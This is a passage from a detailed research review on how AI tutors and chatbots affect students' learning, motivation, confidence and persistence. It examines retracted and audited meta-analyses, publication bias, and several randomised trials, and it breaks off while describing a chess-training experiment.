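Wang and Fan reported an effect of 0.867 on learning performance and one of 0.456 on learning perception, which covered students' engagement and motivation. The journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis". According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, the paper had more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers by then, and Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's inquiries.

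Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, researchers at the Arctic University of Norway, had asked for the retraction in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*. They found many errors in the numbers that Wang and Fan had taken from the original studies. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they also calculated that Wang and Fan's own chart of results implied an effect on learning of about 0.5.

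The selection of studies was also careless. Of the 51 articles, 31 also appeared in Deng and colleagues' review. Lawson and colleagues examined the other 20 and had to exclude four: one duplicated another article, one had itself been retracted, one didn't compare an experimental group with a control group, and one was a meta-analysis. When meta-analyses share this many articles, their similar averages are weak confirmation of each other, and retracting one leaves most of its articles in the other.

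### The audit of October 2026

In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) counted 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which reported substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Ivy Tech community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them by checking a sample of the pooled studies and the statistics used to combine them. He presented the results on 20 October at a webinar hosted by Justin Reich, director of MIT's Teaching Systems Lab.

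O'Neill found impossible statistics, references to papers that don't exist and conclusions that went beyond the data. Some comparisons were unfair. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Other studies didn't measure learning. One found that students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot, a result that can't sensibly be averaged with test scores. According to O'Neill's paper, as quoted in Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, none of the meta-analyses he examined measured a coherent outcome or checked adequately for missing negative results, and all had severe heterogeneity.

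At the webinar, Reich said that all the meta-analyses were flawed. He may be right, but the audit covered only 14 of the 39. It also focused mainly on claims about learning, so it doesn't directly show that the averages for motivation are wrong.

Fang and colleagues published their analysis on 24 September, probably too late for the audit, but its tables give some reason for concern. The average effect was 0.519 in studies of up to four weeks, 0.643 in studies of four to eight weeks and 0.456 in longer studies. All three are below the overall average of 0.764 because they leave out nine effect sizes with no recorded duration. Those nine must average roughly 1.9 to produce the overall figure. An effect that large would make the average student using AI more motivated than about 97% of the control group, which is hard to believe of any change in teaching. Without the nine, the overall average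 would be about 0.55.

Fang and colleagues also compared students' scores at the end of each study without subtracting their earlier scores. Some studies gave AI to one existing class and not to another, so if the AI class was already more motivated, that difference is counted as an effect of the AI. Fan and colleagues subtracted earlier scores where studies reported them. Their average of 0.452 for dispositions is about half of the 0.886 that Fang and colleagues found for motivation among university students. The two analyses also used different definitions and chose different studies, so the treatment of earlier scores may explain only part of the gap.

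### Missing results and small samples

Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. O'Neill found that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. The bias distorts findings most when studies are small, as many of these were. In 33 of Wang and Fan's 51 studies, fewer than 35 students used ChatGPT, according to a criticism by the researcher Ilkka Tuomi reported in Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

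Suppose that AI really raises motivation by 0.2 standard deviations, and that many researchers test this with 35 students in each group. A difference would have to reach about 0.48 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Only about one study in eight would show a significant benefit, and the average effect in those studies would be about 0.6. If journals published only those studies, a meta-analysis would overestimate the effect threefold, even if no study contained errors.

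Statisticians can estimate and partly correct this bias from the pattern of published results, for example by checking whether small studies report larger effects. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, applied such a correction to 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. The corrected average effect on learning was 0.196, about a third of the uncorrected one, with a credible interval from 0.000 to 0.323. The prediction interval ran from −1.521 to 1.908, and no study characteristic reliably predicted where AI would help. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* corrected Wang and Fan's data and found no remaining evidence of a benefit for learning or learning perception.

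Fang and colleagues reported no clear evidence of publication bias, but this offers little reassurance. Their test fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.057), with smaller studies tending to report larger effects. They also included only published or accepted papers in English, so a study abandoned after a disappointing result could not enter the average.

### Novelty and self-report

The novelty effect is the idea that students find a tool exciting because it is new, so gains in motivation will fade as they get used to it. The pooled studies give this little support so far. Motivation gains in Fang and colleagues' analysis did not differ significantly between short and long studies. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* found larger overall effects in programmes of ten weeks or more. If the novelty of chatbots in general explained the gains, they should also have shrunk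 as ChatGPT became familiar, but the average gain was 0.644 in studies published in 2023 and 0.929 in those published in 2025, a difference that was not significant.

But none of these comparisons follows the same students over time. A course that uses AI for a whole term may have a more committed teacher or a better plan than a two-week experiment, and either could offset fading interest. Fang and colleagues also count anything over eight weeks as "long", which is short compared with the years a child spends learning mathematics. Deng and colleagues concluded that researchers still need to find out whether the improvements last.

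Bias from self-report is harder to correct for. Researchers have to ask students about their motivation and self-efficacy because these are partly private, but students know whether they have been using AI. They may give higher ratings because they enjoyed the chatbot or because they sense that the teacher hopes it will work.

Two thirds of the effect sizes in Fan and colleagues' analysis, 88 of 132, came from students' ratings of themselves. These effects averaged 0.508, and those from standardised tests averaged 0.551. The ratings and the tests mostly measured different things, so we can't tell from the similar averages whether either is accurate. A better way to check whether students exaggerate would be to compare what they say about their motivation with what they do, such as how much they practise when nobody requires it.

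Students can also feel better about learning without learning more. The review by Stanford SCALE warns that AI tools can reduce mental effort and make learning more pleasant at the expense of deeper thinking. In the experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI did better on an exercise but gained no more than the control group on a supervised test without it. A student who sees only the exercise score has good reason to feel more capable. A questionnaire given the same day would probably record a real increase in self-efficacy, but that increase might not last beyond the next unaided test.

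### What an average can still tell a reader

The averages are some evidence against a large general harm. If AI had made most of the university students in these studies much less motivated, publication bias would have had to hide most of the results. The averages are weaker evidence of a benefit. Nobody has corrected Fang and colleagues' figure as Bartoš and colleagues corrected the figures for learning, but if it shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.25. If the effect still varied as much between settings, AI would lower motivation in more than a third of them.

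That makes the average a poor guide for a school choosing a product. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, told the October webinar that pooling every use of AI is like asking whether mathematics education works, when the answer depends on how people teach it. The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), a reprint of Barshay's article, reports that preliminary results from O'Neill's own meta-analysis of 44 well-designed experiments average roughly zero but range from very helpful to very harmful. The averages for motivation are even less useful to a designer, because they estimate total effects without holding students' knowledge constant.

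The averages are more useful for planning research. A researcher who expects an effect of 0.764 needs about 28 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A researcher who expects an effect of 0.2 needs about 390 in each group, and more if the study assigns whole classes rather than individual students. The largest sample in Fang and colleagues' analysis had 486 students in total, fewer than the roughly 780 needed to detect an effect of 0.2.

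## What do randomised trials find about confidence, motivation and enjoyment?

Individual trials show a particular tutor's effects on students more clearly than pooled averages do, but what students rated varied a lot between trials. They rated the tutor in some, the session or the task in others, and the subject in a few.

Most of the ratings below come from questionnaires that students filled in soon after one or two sessions, so they are better evidence of students' emotions than of their lasting attitudes.

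### Confidence

Cen and colleagues ran a closely controlled classroom comparison of a step-based tutor and paper practice. Each ninth-grader practised reading linear graphs in one session of about 40 minutes and drawing them in another, using the tutor for one unit and paper for the other. The researchers matched the problems and balanced which format came first, so they could compare students' confidence in the skills practised with the tutor and those practised on paper.

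Students learned more with the tutor, by about half a standard deviation (0.53, *p* = 0.020). Their self-efficacy ended only 0.09 standard deviations higher, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.63). The tutor may still have made students feel more able, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.43 and we should expect only a small rise. If each standard deviation of extra learning raised self-efficacy by 0.2 standard deviations, the tutor's advantage in learning would add about 0.1, almost exactly the observed difference. The result is consistent with the tutor having no effect on confidence among students with equal knowledge, but also with a modest effect in either direction.

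The analysis included only 54 of the 97 students because the others had gaps in their surveys or tests. Students who skip questions in a survey about mathematics may well be less keen on it. All students gave their final ratings after the second test, so those who had used the tutor first were rating a skill they had practised days earlier.

A longer trial, reported in *Interact more, learn more?*, also found no clear effect from a tutor in an introductory university marketing course. The tutor used retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it looked up relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and based its answers on them. Students who used it did not differ significantly from those taught conventionally in their interest in the course, self-efficacy or performance. *AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports the same result for about 450 undergraduates over a semester, some in classrooms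 and some online. The two papers may well describe the same trial, since the type of tutor and most of the outcomes match, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

A null result from 450 students is much more informative than one from 54. If the researchers split the 450 students evenly and assigned them individually, a non-significant difference would put the true effect below about 0.4 standard deviations, well short of the pooled average of 0.764 for motivation. In the marketing course, students who used the tutor more often did not differ on any of the three outcomes from those who used it less. But students chose how often to use it, so if struggling students asked for the most help, their weaker start could have hidden a real benefit.

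A smaller school trial did find a gain in confidence. *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* divided 90 tenth-graders into three groups. One was a control group, and another learned science through argument-driven inquiry, in which students build an explanation and defend it with evidence. The third did the same with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which is meant to guide students with questions. After adjustment for starting scores, the AI group reported higher self-efficacy and cognitive engagement than the other two.

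This trial is more useful than most because both groups learned by the same method. However, the AI group got more individual feedback, since the chatbot could respond to every argument a student made. The AI group also improved more in scientific argumentation and critical thinking, so some of its extra confidence may reflect extra skill. With only about 30 students in each group, the measured effect may also be too large, as is often the case in small studies with significant results.

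The design of the tutors might explain why the two trials disagree. Students in the marketing course could largely ignore their tutor, while the tenth-graders worked through a lesson in which the chatbot kept asking them to reason. Bandura's theory predicts that the second design will build more confidence, because students do the work themselves and can attribute their success to it. But the trials also differ in students' age, subject, length and size. The larger trial is the better guide to what happens when a university adds an optional chatbot to a course. Given the smaller trial's result, a bigger trial of Socratic tutoring in schools would be worth running.

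### Enjoyment and motivation during a session

The best-known positive result comes from Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues compared a custom AI tutor with an active learning class, in which students work on problems instead of mainly listening. Students learned more in less time with the tutor and felt more engaged and motivated.

Comparing the tutor with an active-learning class is a demanding test, because active learning is usually considered good teaching and the researchers built the tutor on the same principles. However, a student alone with a tutor can also work at her own pace and make mistakes in private. The gain in motivation is the combined effect of the tutor and these conditions, and well-made self-paced exercises might produce some of it.

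Students seem to enjoy a task more with an ordinary chatbot too, though the evidence is weaker. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. One group could use any generative AI and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The other could use only traditional resources, such as Wikipedia and the library website.

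Students without AI rated their enjoyment of the task at 5.22 out of 10 on average. Access to AI raised enjoyment by 0.58 points (*p* = 0.063) and how skilled or effective students felt by only 0.06 points (*p* = 0.83). About 70% of those with access used AI, so if access made no difference to the rest, it raised enjoyment by roughly 0.85 points among those who used it. Students gave these ratings before they took the test, so their results could not have influenced the ratings.

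Contractor and Reyes point to a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with professionals, in which ChatGPT raised enjoyment of a task by 0.47 standard deviations and self-efficacy by 0.19, though the self-efficacy gain was not statistically significant. The pooled studies of ChatGPT likewise found gains in motivation without clear gains in self-efficacy. This pattern is not yet established. In the Middlebury experiment, the margin of error was about 0.6 points either way for both ratings, so the two effects could be equal. The "skilled or effective" rating also referred to a task that students had just done with AI available, so it is a poor measure of confidence in working alone.

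Students with AI may have enjoyed the work more partly because they learned more. Contrary to the earlier account of this experiment, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a supervised test without AI. They also spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. A research assistant who read the chat logs judged that 61% of the AI users had worked with it, 9% had got it to do the work for them and 27% had done both. The average gain in enjoyment covers all of these students, so we can't tell from it whether they enjoyed understanding gene editing or not having to write about it.

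Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether people can also enjoy a tutor that makes them do more work. They recruited 400 American adults online who had failed to write an equation for a fence of fixed length along a river. The participants then tried three harder fence problems, such as one for a yard with a gate. After each attempt, one group saw the correct answer and another also saw a general explanation. A third group got the general explanation and, if they had made a mistake, an AI's explanation of it. The last group chatted with a Socratic tutor, which asked questions to lead them to the right equation and revealed it only if they had not found it after six replies.

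The researchers preregistered a prediction that the questioning would feel like a burden. The questioning took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 in the other groups, but people in the Socratic group found the session more interesting and less frustrating. The table compares the Socratic group with the two groups that received explanations.

| Outcome | Difference with Socratic tutoring (standard deviations) | *p* |
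|---|---|---|
| Interest in the session | +0.38 | 0.002 |
| Interest in learning more about these equations | +0.24 | 0.055 |
| Frustration | −0.39 | 0.002 |
| How draining and effortful the session felt | −0.38 | 0.002 |
| Score on test questions like the practice problems | +0.24 | 0.048 |

The AI's personal explanations, by contrast, made no significant difference to any of these compared with the general explanation alone, so tailoring the text to the person's mistake does not seem to be what people liked. Asher and colleagues think people liked the experience of correcting a mistake. The Socratic tutor led people to the correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors. Within that group, each error a person resolved was associated with 0.43 standard deviations less frustration and 0.45 more interest in the session than an error left unresolved. These differences were about as large as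 those associated with getting a problem right first time.

This fits the prediction that hints improve feelings when they get the student to the answer and worsen them when they don't. It is weaker evidence than the main comparison because nobody randomised who resolved their errors. People who pick up algebra quickly would probably resolve more errors and enjoy the session more anyway. About one in nine of those who made a mistake resolved none, and they may have felt worse than they would have with a plain explanation. The participants were also paid adults who did only three problems, so school students who do dozens a week might enjoy the questions less.

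Giving students more guidance on how to use a chatbot seems to have less effect on their motivation. In *Scaffolding Generative AI as a Tutor* (2026), 175 first-semester university students did the same academic task with AI in a four-hour session. One group had a template for writing prompts, another had the template plus guidance on refining prompts and reflecting on the replies, and a third had neither. Motivation stayed about the same in all three groups. The groups were not randomised and everyone used AI, so this study can't show whether AI affects motivation.

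### Does liking the session carry over to the subject?

Of the trials above, the one by Asher and colleagues is the most useful here because it measured both interest in the session and interest in the equations. The effect on interest in the session was clear (0.38), while the effect on interest in the equations narrowly missed significance (0.24, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.49). The two estimates are close together, so these results don't show that the tutor improved one and not the other. Some of the interest in the session may well have carried over to the equations, at least for the few minutes between the practice and the questionnaire.

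Results over a whole course are less encouraging. The marketing trial found no significant effect on students' interest in the course. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave teachers an AI support tool. Intrinsic motivation, meaning motivation that comes from the work itself, fell by 0.11 standard deviations among these teachers' students, who also rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. The study is listed in Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Outcomes*, a catalogue of studies with AI-generated summaries that people review.

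The study tested a tool for teachers, not an AI tutor, and an effect of 0.11 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move an average student down to about the 46th percentile. But the study is a reminder that students' feelings about a subject depend partly on the person teaching it. A school that brings in an AI tutor might change how its teachers spend their time, and an experiment that compares a few sessions of practice would miss any effect of that change.

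So the gains appear mainly where researchers asked about a session rather than a course. Perhaps students like the sessions without coming to like the subject any better. Or perhaps they do like the subject better at first, but the effect wears off before researchers ask about the course. The trials can't separate these explanations because researchers asked about sessions in short studies and about courses in longer ones. Asking both questions after the first session and again at the end of term would make it much easier to tell which explanation is right.

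Liking the tutor is a separate outcome, and it can fall when a tutor asks for more thought. According to Stanford SCALE Initiative, *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2026) studied programming students who could get AI-generated hints. Students who had to reflect before receiving a hint wrote better reflections than those who reflected afterwards, but were less satisfied with the hints. The Socratic fence tutor shows that extra work doesn't always make a tutor less popular. One possible reason is that people could see where its questions were leading, while having to reflect first delays the hint a student wants.

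### Does it matter whether students think the tutor is human?

Human and AI tutors usually give different help, so comparing them can't show whether students react to the help or to who provides it. To separate the two, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, told 27 computer science students that they would have one text-chat session with a human tutor and another with an AI, each lasting about half an hour. In fact, the same researcher typed the replies in both, following the same guidelines. The students practised explaining in plain English what short pieces of code do, and rated the tutor after each session.

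| Rating | Maximum | Median for "human" | Median for "AI" | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the student's own choices and views | 36 | 29 | 27 | 0.079 |
| Feeling competent | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Feeling connected to the tutor | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment of working with the tutor | 12 | 11 | 10 | 0.048 |

Vu and colleagues made four comparisons, so they required a *p*-value below 0.0125, and none of the differences met that standard. The largest difference was in connection, and much of it came from the statement "The tutor cares about me". This fits the interviews, in which eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection. The label had no visible effect on how competent students felt, but 27 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

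Several students found the AI's praise or humour artificial. One asked why the AI was telling them it was laughing. Similarly, in earlier research on computer feedback on essays, some people dismissed praise because they assumed the program gave it to everyone. But other students in this study accepted the encouragement as sincere. One who had started with little confidence said the AI's compliments made them feel they could succeed.

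Five students felt more pressure or anxiety when they believed the tutor was human, and one of them thought an AI "wouldn't judge" their mistakes. Some said the pressure made them try harder. Students may therefore find an AI tutor comforting, and some may find it less motivating, because they don't feel anyone is watching.

Students can also read an AI's help as a judgement of them. When a session ran over time, the tutor sometimes offered to give the answer. Three students found this discouraging because it suggested that the tutor had lost confidence in them, and two of the three had been told that the tutor was an AI. Their reaction is consistent with the experiments on human help. Two comments from university students are weak evidence, but they show that the reaction is possible.

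The study has weaknesses besides its size. Vu and colleagues did not check whether students believed the labels, and several students said the "human" sounded like an AI. Such doubts would shrink any difference the labels made. For the first ten students, the tutor knew which label was in use. The researchers then hid this and found no clear change in the tutor's behaviour. Nine students warned that their two sessions might have felt different simply because the problems differed.

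### Adding emotional support

Is it worth building a tutor that acts as if it cares about students if some of them doubt that a program can? Developers were trying this before large language models. D'Mello and Graesser made a version of AutoTutor that responded to students' emotions, and Vu and colleagues mention a tutoring system designed to respond to the emotions of beginner programmers. Language models make this much easier, since a developer can ask for emotional support in the instructions to the model.

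Diordiev, Stenberdt and Makransky (2025), in *Designing Emotionally Intelligent Generative AI*, randomly assigned 144 high school students to one of three chatbots. The first was ordinary ChatGPT, the second added support for self-regulated learning (planning, monitoring and reflecting on one's work), and the third added both this and emotional support. The researchers measured enjoyment, boredom, hopelessness, self-efficacy and trust before the session, after it and at a follow-up.

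Only the version with emotional support did significantly better than ChatGPT at increasing enjoyment and reducing boredom. That version also helped students plan and reflect, so its advantage could come from the combination. A direct comparison with the version that lacked only emotional support isolates its effect. According to the preprint's abstract, enjoyment and boredom did not differ significantly between those two versions. They may have had nearly the same effect, with the version without emotional support falling just short of a significant advantage over ChatGPT. However, with only about 48 students per group, a moderate benefit of emotional support could easily go undetected.

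The preprint's results on knowledge show how much this kind of comparison can mislead. All three groups learned, and only the ChatGPT group then declined significantly by the follow-up, but this doesn't show that the other chatbots produced more durable learning. According to Stanford SCALE Initiative's summary of the journal version, published in October 2026 as *Prompt-Based Emotional Scaffolding in Generative AI*, the changes between the end of the session and the follow-up did not differ significantly between the groups. Both results can be true, but the comparison between groups is the one that bears on which chatbot to choose.

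The preprint's abstract lists self-efficacy among the outcomes but doesn't describe any effect on it, or on hopelessness or trust. The abstract would probably have mentioned a clear improvement. On this evidence, emotional support may make a session with a chatbot more pleasant, but there is little reason yet to think it makes students feel more able. That would fit Bandura's view that reassurance on its own is a weak source of confidence. All three groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether students would have enjoyed the lesson more or less without a chatbot.

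### Who gains and who loses

The experiments on praise found opposite effects on different children. The AI trials offer only a few clues about whether tutors have them too.

Cen and colleagues found that students who began with lower self-efficacy learned more than the others, whether they used the tutor or paper. Among these less confident students, those who liked the tutor more learned more from it, while those who liked paper less learned more from paper. The researchers suggest that students who disliked paper may have asked for help or tried harder, but they did not measure either. The statistical evidence for the whole pattern is fairly strong (*p* = 0.011), but the result is complicated and comes from 54 students, who said how much they liked each format only after the tests. It needs repeating before a school uses it to decide which students use the tutor and which use paper.

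Those results concern learning. For confidence, the study found no significant difference in the tutor's effect between students who started out confident and those who did not. The strongest predictor of self-efficacy at the end was self-efficacy at the start, which is unsurprising after two sessions.

In the fence experiment, Socratic tutoring reduced the sense of effort and strain most for people with the lowest scores on the first problem (*p* = 0.030). The pattern was similar but not significant for frustration (*p* = 0.067), which Asher and colleagues had worried a stream of questions would cause in people who knew very little. There was no such pattern for interest. Everyone had got that first problem wrong, so these results compare people who were partly right with people who had little idea. They don't show how the tutor would suit someone who already knew the material.

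In the marketing course, students who attended in person used the tutor more than online students, and students without a job used it more than those who were working. People with little spare time therefore used it less, even though AI tutors are often presented as a help for them because they are available at any hour. They probably did not miss out on anything, since using the tutor more was not associated with more interest, confidence or learning.

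None of the results described here compares how an AI tutor affected the feelings of male and female participants. This is a serious gap because, if women and men react differently, a trial's average result could depend on its share of women. That share was 59% in the fence experiment and 33% in the code-explanation study.

The evidence is also weaker for younger students, because most of the participants were undergraduates or older. The pooled studies suggest that gains in motivation are smaller in schools than in universities. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* describes one study of sixth-graders, only slightly older than Ines, who learned mathematics and physics with custom chatbots. The chatbots' explanations improved their self-efficacy, their interest in the moment and energising positive emotions such as enjoyment. This is encouraging for younger students,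 but the finding is about explanations, and Ines's tutor might mainly ask questions.

### The large school trials

The trials with the most schoolchildren mainly report effects on achievement rather than feelings. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The researchers had set up Khanmigo to coach students without giving answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy practice produces without generative AI.

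How students used the tutor in that trial gives some indication of how they felt about it. Asher and colleagues report that nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. Students used it in just 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. They may have disliked typing, preferred to ask a friend, or found Khan Academy's ordinary hints good enough. Whatever the reason, a tutor that students mostly ignore is unlikely to have much effect on how they feel about mathematics. A questionnaire given to everyone in such a trial would measure the effect of having a tutor available, which could be close to zero even if the tutor strongly affected the few who used it a lot.

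In a 2025 trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 on the British mathematics platform Eedi, Google's LearnLM, a language model for tutoring, drafted replies to students' questions. A human tutor approved or edited each reply before sending it. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* summarises this trial and another of AI in live chat tutoring. It reports better academic outcomes in both, and treats the value of a personal connection with a human tutor as an open question. That question seems worth measuring, because the "human" and "AI" ratings in the study of tutor labels differed most on connection.

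Trials suggest that getting younger children to use an AI tutor at all may be much harder than schools assume. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes these trials, which involved 355 pupils in grades 1 to 5 in two American school districts. Some pupils used an AI reading tutor on their own and others used it with support from a human tutor. If pupils hardly use the tutor, researchers can learn little about how it affects their feelings about reading, even from a large trial.

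## Do students give up sooner once the AI is taken away?

A student can enjoy working with an AI and still be less willing to struggle with a problem alone afterwards. Students' ratings of the session wouldn't show this, so researchers need to take the AI away and see what students do. Liu and colleagues did this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults, and concluded that AI makes people worse at solving problems on their own and quicker to give up. The evidence that people solved fewer problems is fairly good, but the evidence that they became less persistent is weaker and harder to interpret.

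### Three experiments with a skip button

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and was encouraged to use it, while the control group worked alone. Then the AI group lost the sidebar, and everyone got three more problems, any of which they could skip. The AI group had read at the start that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems but didn't know which ones, so its removal probably surprised most of them.

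The second experiment, with 667 people, began with a pretest of three short problems, which everyone did without AI. This time the control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples of how to add, multiply and divide fractions, and lost it when the AI group lost the chatbot. If losing any kind of help discourages people, both groups should have been affected, although a few worked examples are a much smaller loss than a chatbot that gives answers.

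In the third experiment, 201 participants answered practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each question gave two short passages and asked, for example, how the author of one would respond to the other. After five questions, the researchers removed the AI and gave participants three more as a test. They also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the passages in that time.

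| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| Test problems skipped by AI group | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Test problems skipped by control group | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| AI group's shortfall in problems solved | 17 points | 6 points | 13 points |

In the reading experiment, the AI group solved 76% of the test problems and the control group 89%.

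The difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment, which was by far the largest. The margin of error was roughly 4 percentage points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 7 points. In the reading experiment the difference was significant (*p* = 0.008), but few questions were skipped. After exclusions, the AI group skipped about 20 questions out of 255 and the control group two or three out of 249. When the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group as a check, its skip rate fell from 8% to 6%, still significantly higher than the control group's.

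### Lost persistence or lost skill?

Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of motivation, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. But several features of the experiments could have raised the AI group's skip rate without making anyone less persistent.

The most serious problem is that the researchers excluded 26% of the control group from the first experiment but only 3% of the AI group, whose members could use the AI to reach the required three correct practice answers. If the two groups started out alike, about 44 of the people who remained in the AI group would have been excluded if they had worked alone. Those 44 would account for the entire difference in skipping if they skipped half of the test problems, and for the entire difference in solving if they solved only about 3%. The second assumption is more extreme, but it is possible for people who can't solve three problems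 out of twelve.

Persistence is also hard to separate from skill in all three experiments. In the second experiment, the researchers scored skipped problems as wrong, so a higher skip rate also lowers the solve rate. If they used the same rule throughout, we can calculate what share of the problems people attempted they solved. In the first experiment, this was about 71% for the AI group and 83% for the control group. In the reading experiment, it was 83% and 90%. People who had used AI therefore did worse even on problems they attempted, which suggests that they were less skilled, less careful or both.

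The control group had also had more useful practice. In both fractions experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated a practice problem, and another test problem included the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4. People in the control group had already worked through that sum by themselves, while many in the AI group had only seen the answer. The experiments therefore estimate AI's total effect on skipping, but not what the effect would be if both groups knew the same amount. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis of the second experiment using only people who had solved all three opening problems. The AI group still solved fewer test problems (78% against 85%, *p* = 0.03), but the difference in skipping was small (7% against 5%, *p* = 0.47). This check makes the groups' starting skill more similar, but it can't remove a difference in skill that developed during practice.

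The reading experiment is better evidence of a change in motivation. Five practice questions are unlikely to improve an adult's reading much, so the groups probably had similar skill at the test. The questions were also multiple choice, so someone who was stuck could have guessed without penalty.

Even there, the instructions may have contributed. Only the control group was encouraged to take its time working through the questions and, in the second fractions experiment, to use pen and paper. People who have spent ten minutes working slowly, perhaps on paper, may well keep doing so during the test.

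Another objection concerns motivation. In *Currently reading Poulidis et al.* (2026), Mirjam Glessmer, who blogs about oceanography and teaching, asks why people should have been motivated at all after being encouraged to use AI and then suddenly losing it. Participants received about $3 however long they took and however many problems they solved, which rewarded them for finishing fast. The flat payment can't explain the difference between the groups by itself, because both received it. But it probably made skipping problems more tempting for people who had just discovered how quickly the task could go with AI. Students with an exam coming up have a reason to keep trying that these participants lacked.

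### People who asked for hints

In the second experiment, people could use the AI however they liked. Judging by the paper's test statistics, about 190 used it mainly to get answers and about 80 to get hints. From the opening problems to the test, the skip rate rose by 11 percentage points among those who asked for answers, 4 points among those who asked for hints and 6 points in the control group. Liu and colleagues cautiously suggest that a Socratic AI might avoid the loss of persistence.

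However, these people chose how to use the AI. Those who wanted to finish quickly probably asked for more answers and would have skipped more problems anyway. Measuring the change from the opening problems does little to correct for this, because those problems were so easy that hardly anyone in the control group skipped them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same criticism of several experiments that randomise access to AI but not how people use it. In the Middlebury essay experiment, for example, the learning gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI for explanations, but stronger or more motivated students may have been more likely to do that.

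*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned physics students to receive either recommended AI hints or recommended workbook answers with explanations. The outcome was self-regulated learning, which is related to persistence but broader. Among the top third of students, it fell by 0.48 standard deviations with hints and by 0.97 with answers. Other students showed no significant change, and the difference between the two kinds of help was not significant. The top third included 41 students, so these estimates are very imprecise, but they don't show that hints avoid the decline.

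### Two possible causes

If AI does make people give up sooner, why might that be? Liu and colleagues propose two causes, neither of which their experiments tested.

One possible reason is that people come to expect work to take less time. Suppose Ines needs four minutes to divide two fractions by herself and ten seconds with a homework assistant. After enough ten-second answers, four minutes may start to feel unreasonably slow, even though the problem is no harder than before. Liu and colleagues compare this to the way people get used to a higher standard of living and then feel deprived without it. The change could reinforce itself, because working alone feels more burdensome each time, which gives Ines more reason to ask the assistant again.

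The other is that people who hand over their work never find out what they can do. Solving a problem after three minutes of struggle teaches a student that confusion can end well, but a student who asks for the answer after twenty seconds misses that experience. This is close to Bandura's view that people's own successes are their main source of confidence, except that Liu and colleagues emphasise whether people judge their ability accurately.

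The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the AI changed how quickly people expect to make progress, other slow tasks should feel tedious too, even ones it never helped with, and the effect should fade as people get used to working at their own pace again. If people instead don't know what they can do on their own, the effect should mainly appear on the kind of problem they handed over, and a few early successes without help should reverse it. A change that appears within 15 minutes could also have a more ordinary explanation. For instance, the control group was warmed up when the test began, while many people in the AI group were doing their first hard problem of the session.

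Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI. They say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether months of use would make it larger.

### Twelve weeks of chess

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a much longer experiment, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They recruited 216 chess club members who had been training for at least a year, about half of them aged 18 or younger. For 12 weeks, alongside their usual coaching, the students played training games on an app against a chess engine set to their level.

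According to the platform's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all students received automatic alerts that the position on the board held an important opportunity, but the alerts did not name the move. After the student moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed. The only difference was that one randomly chosen group also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move.

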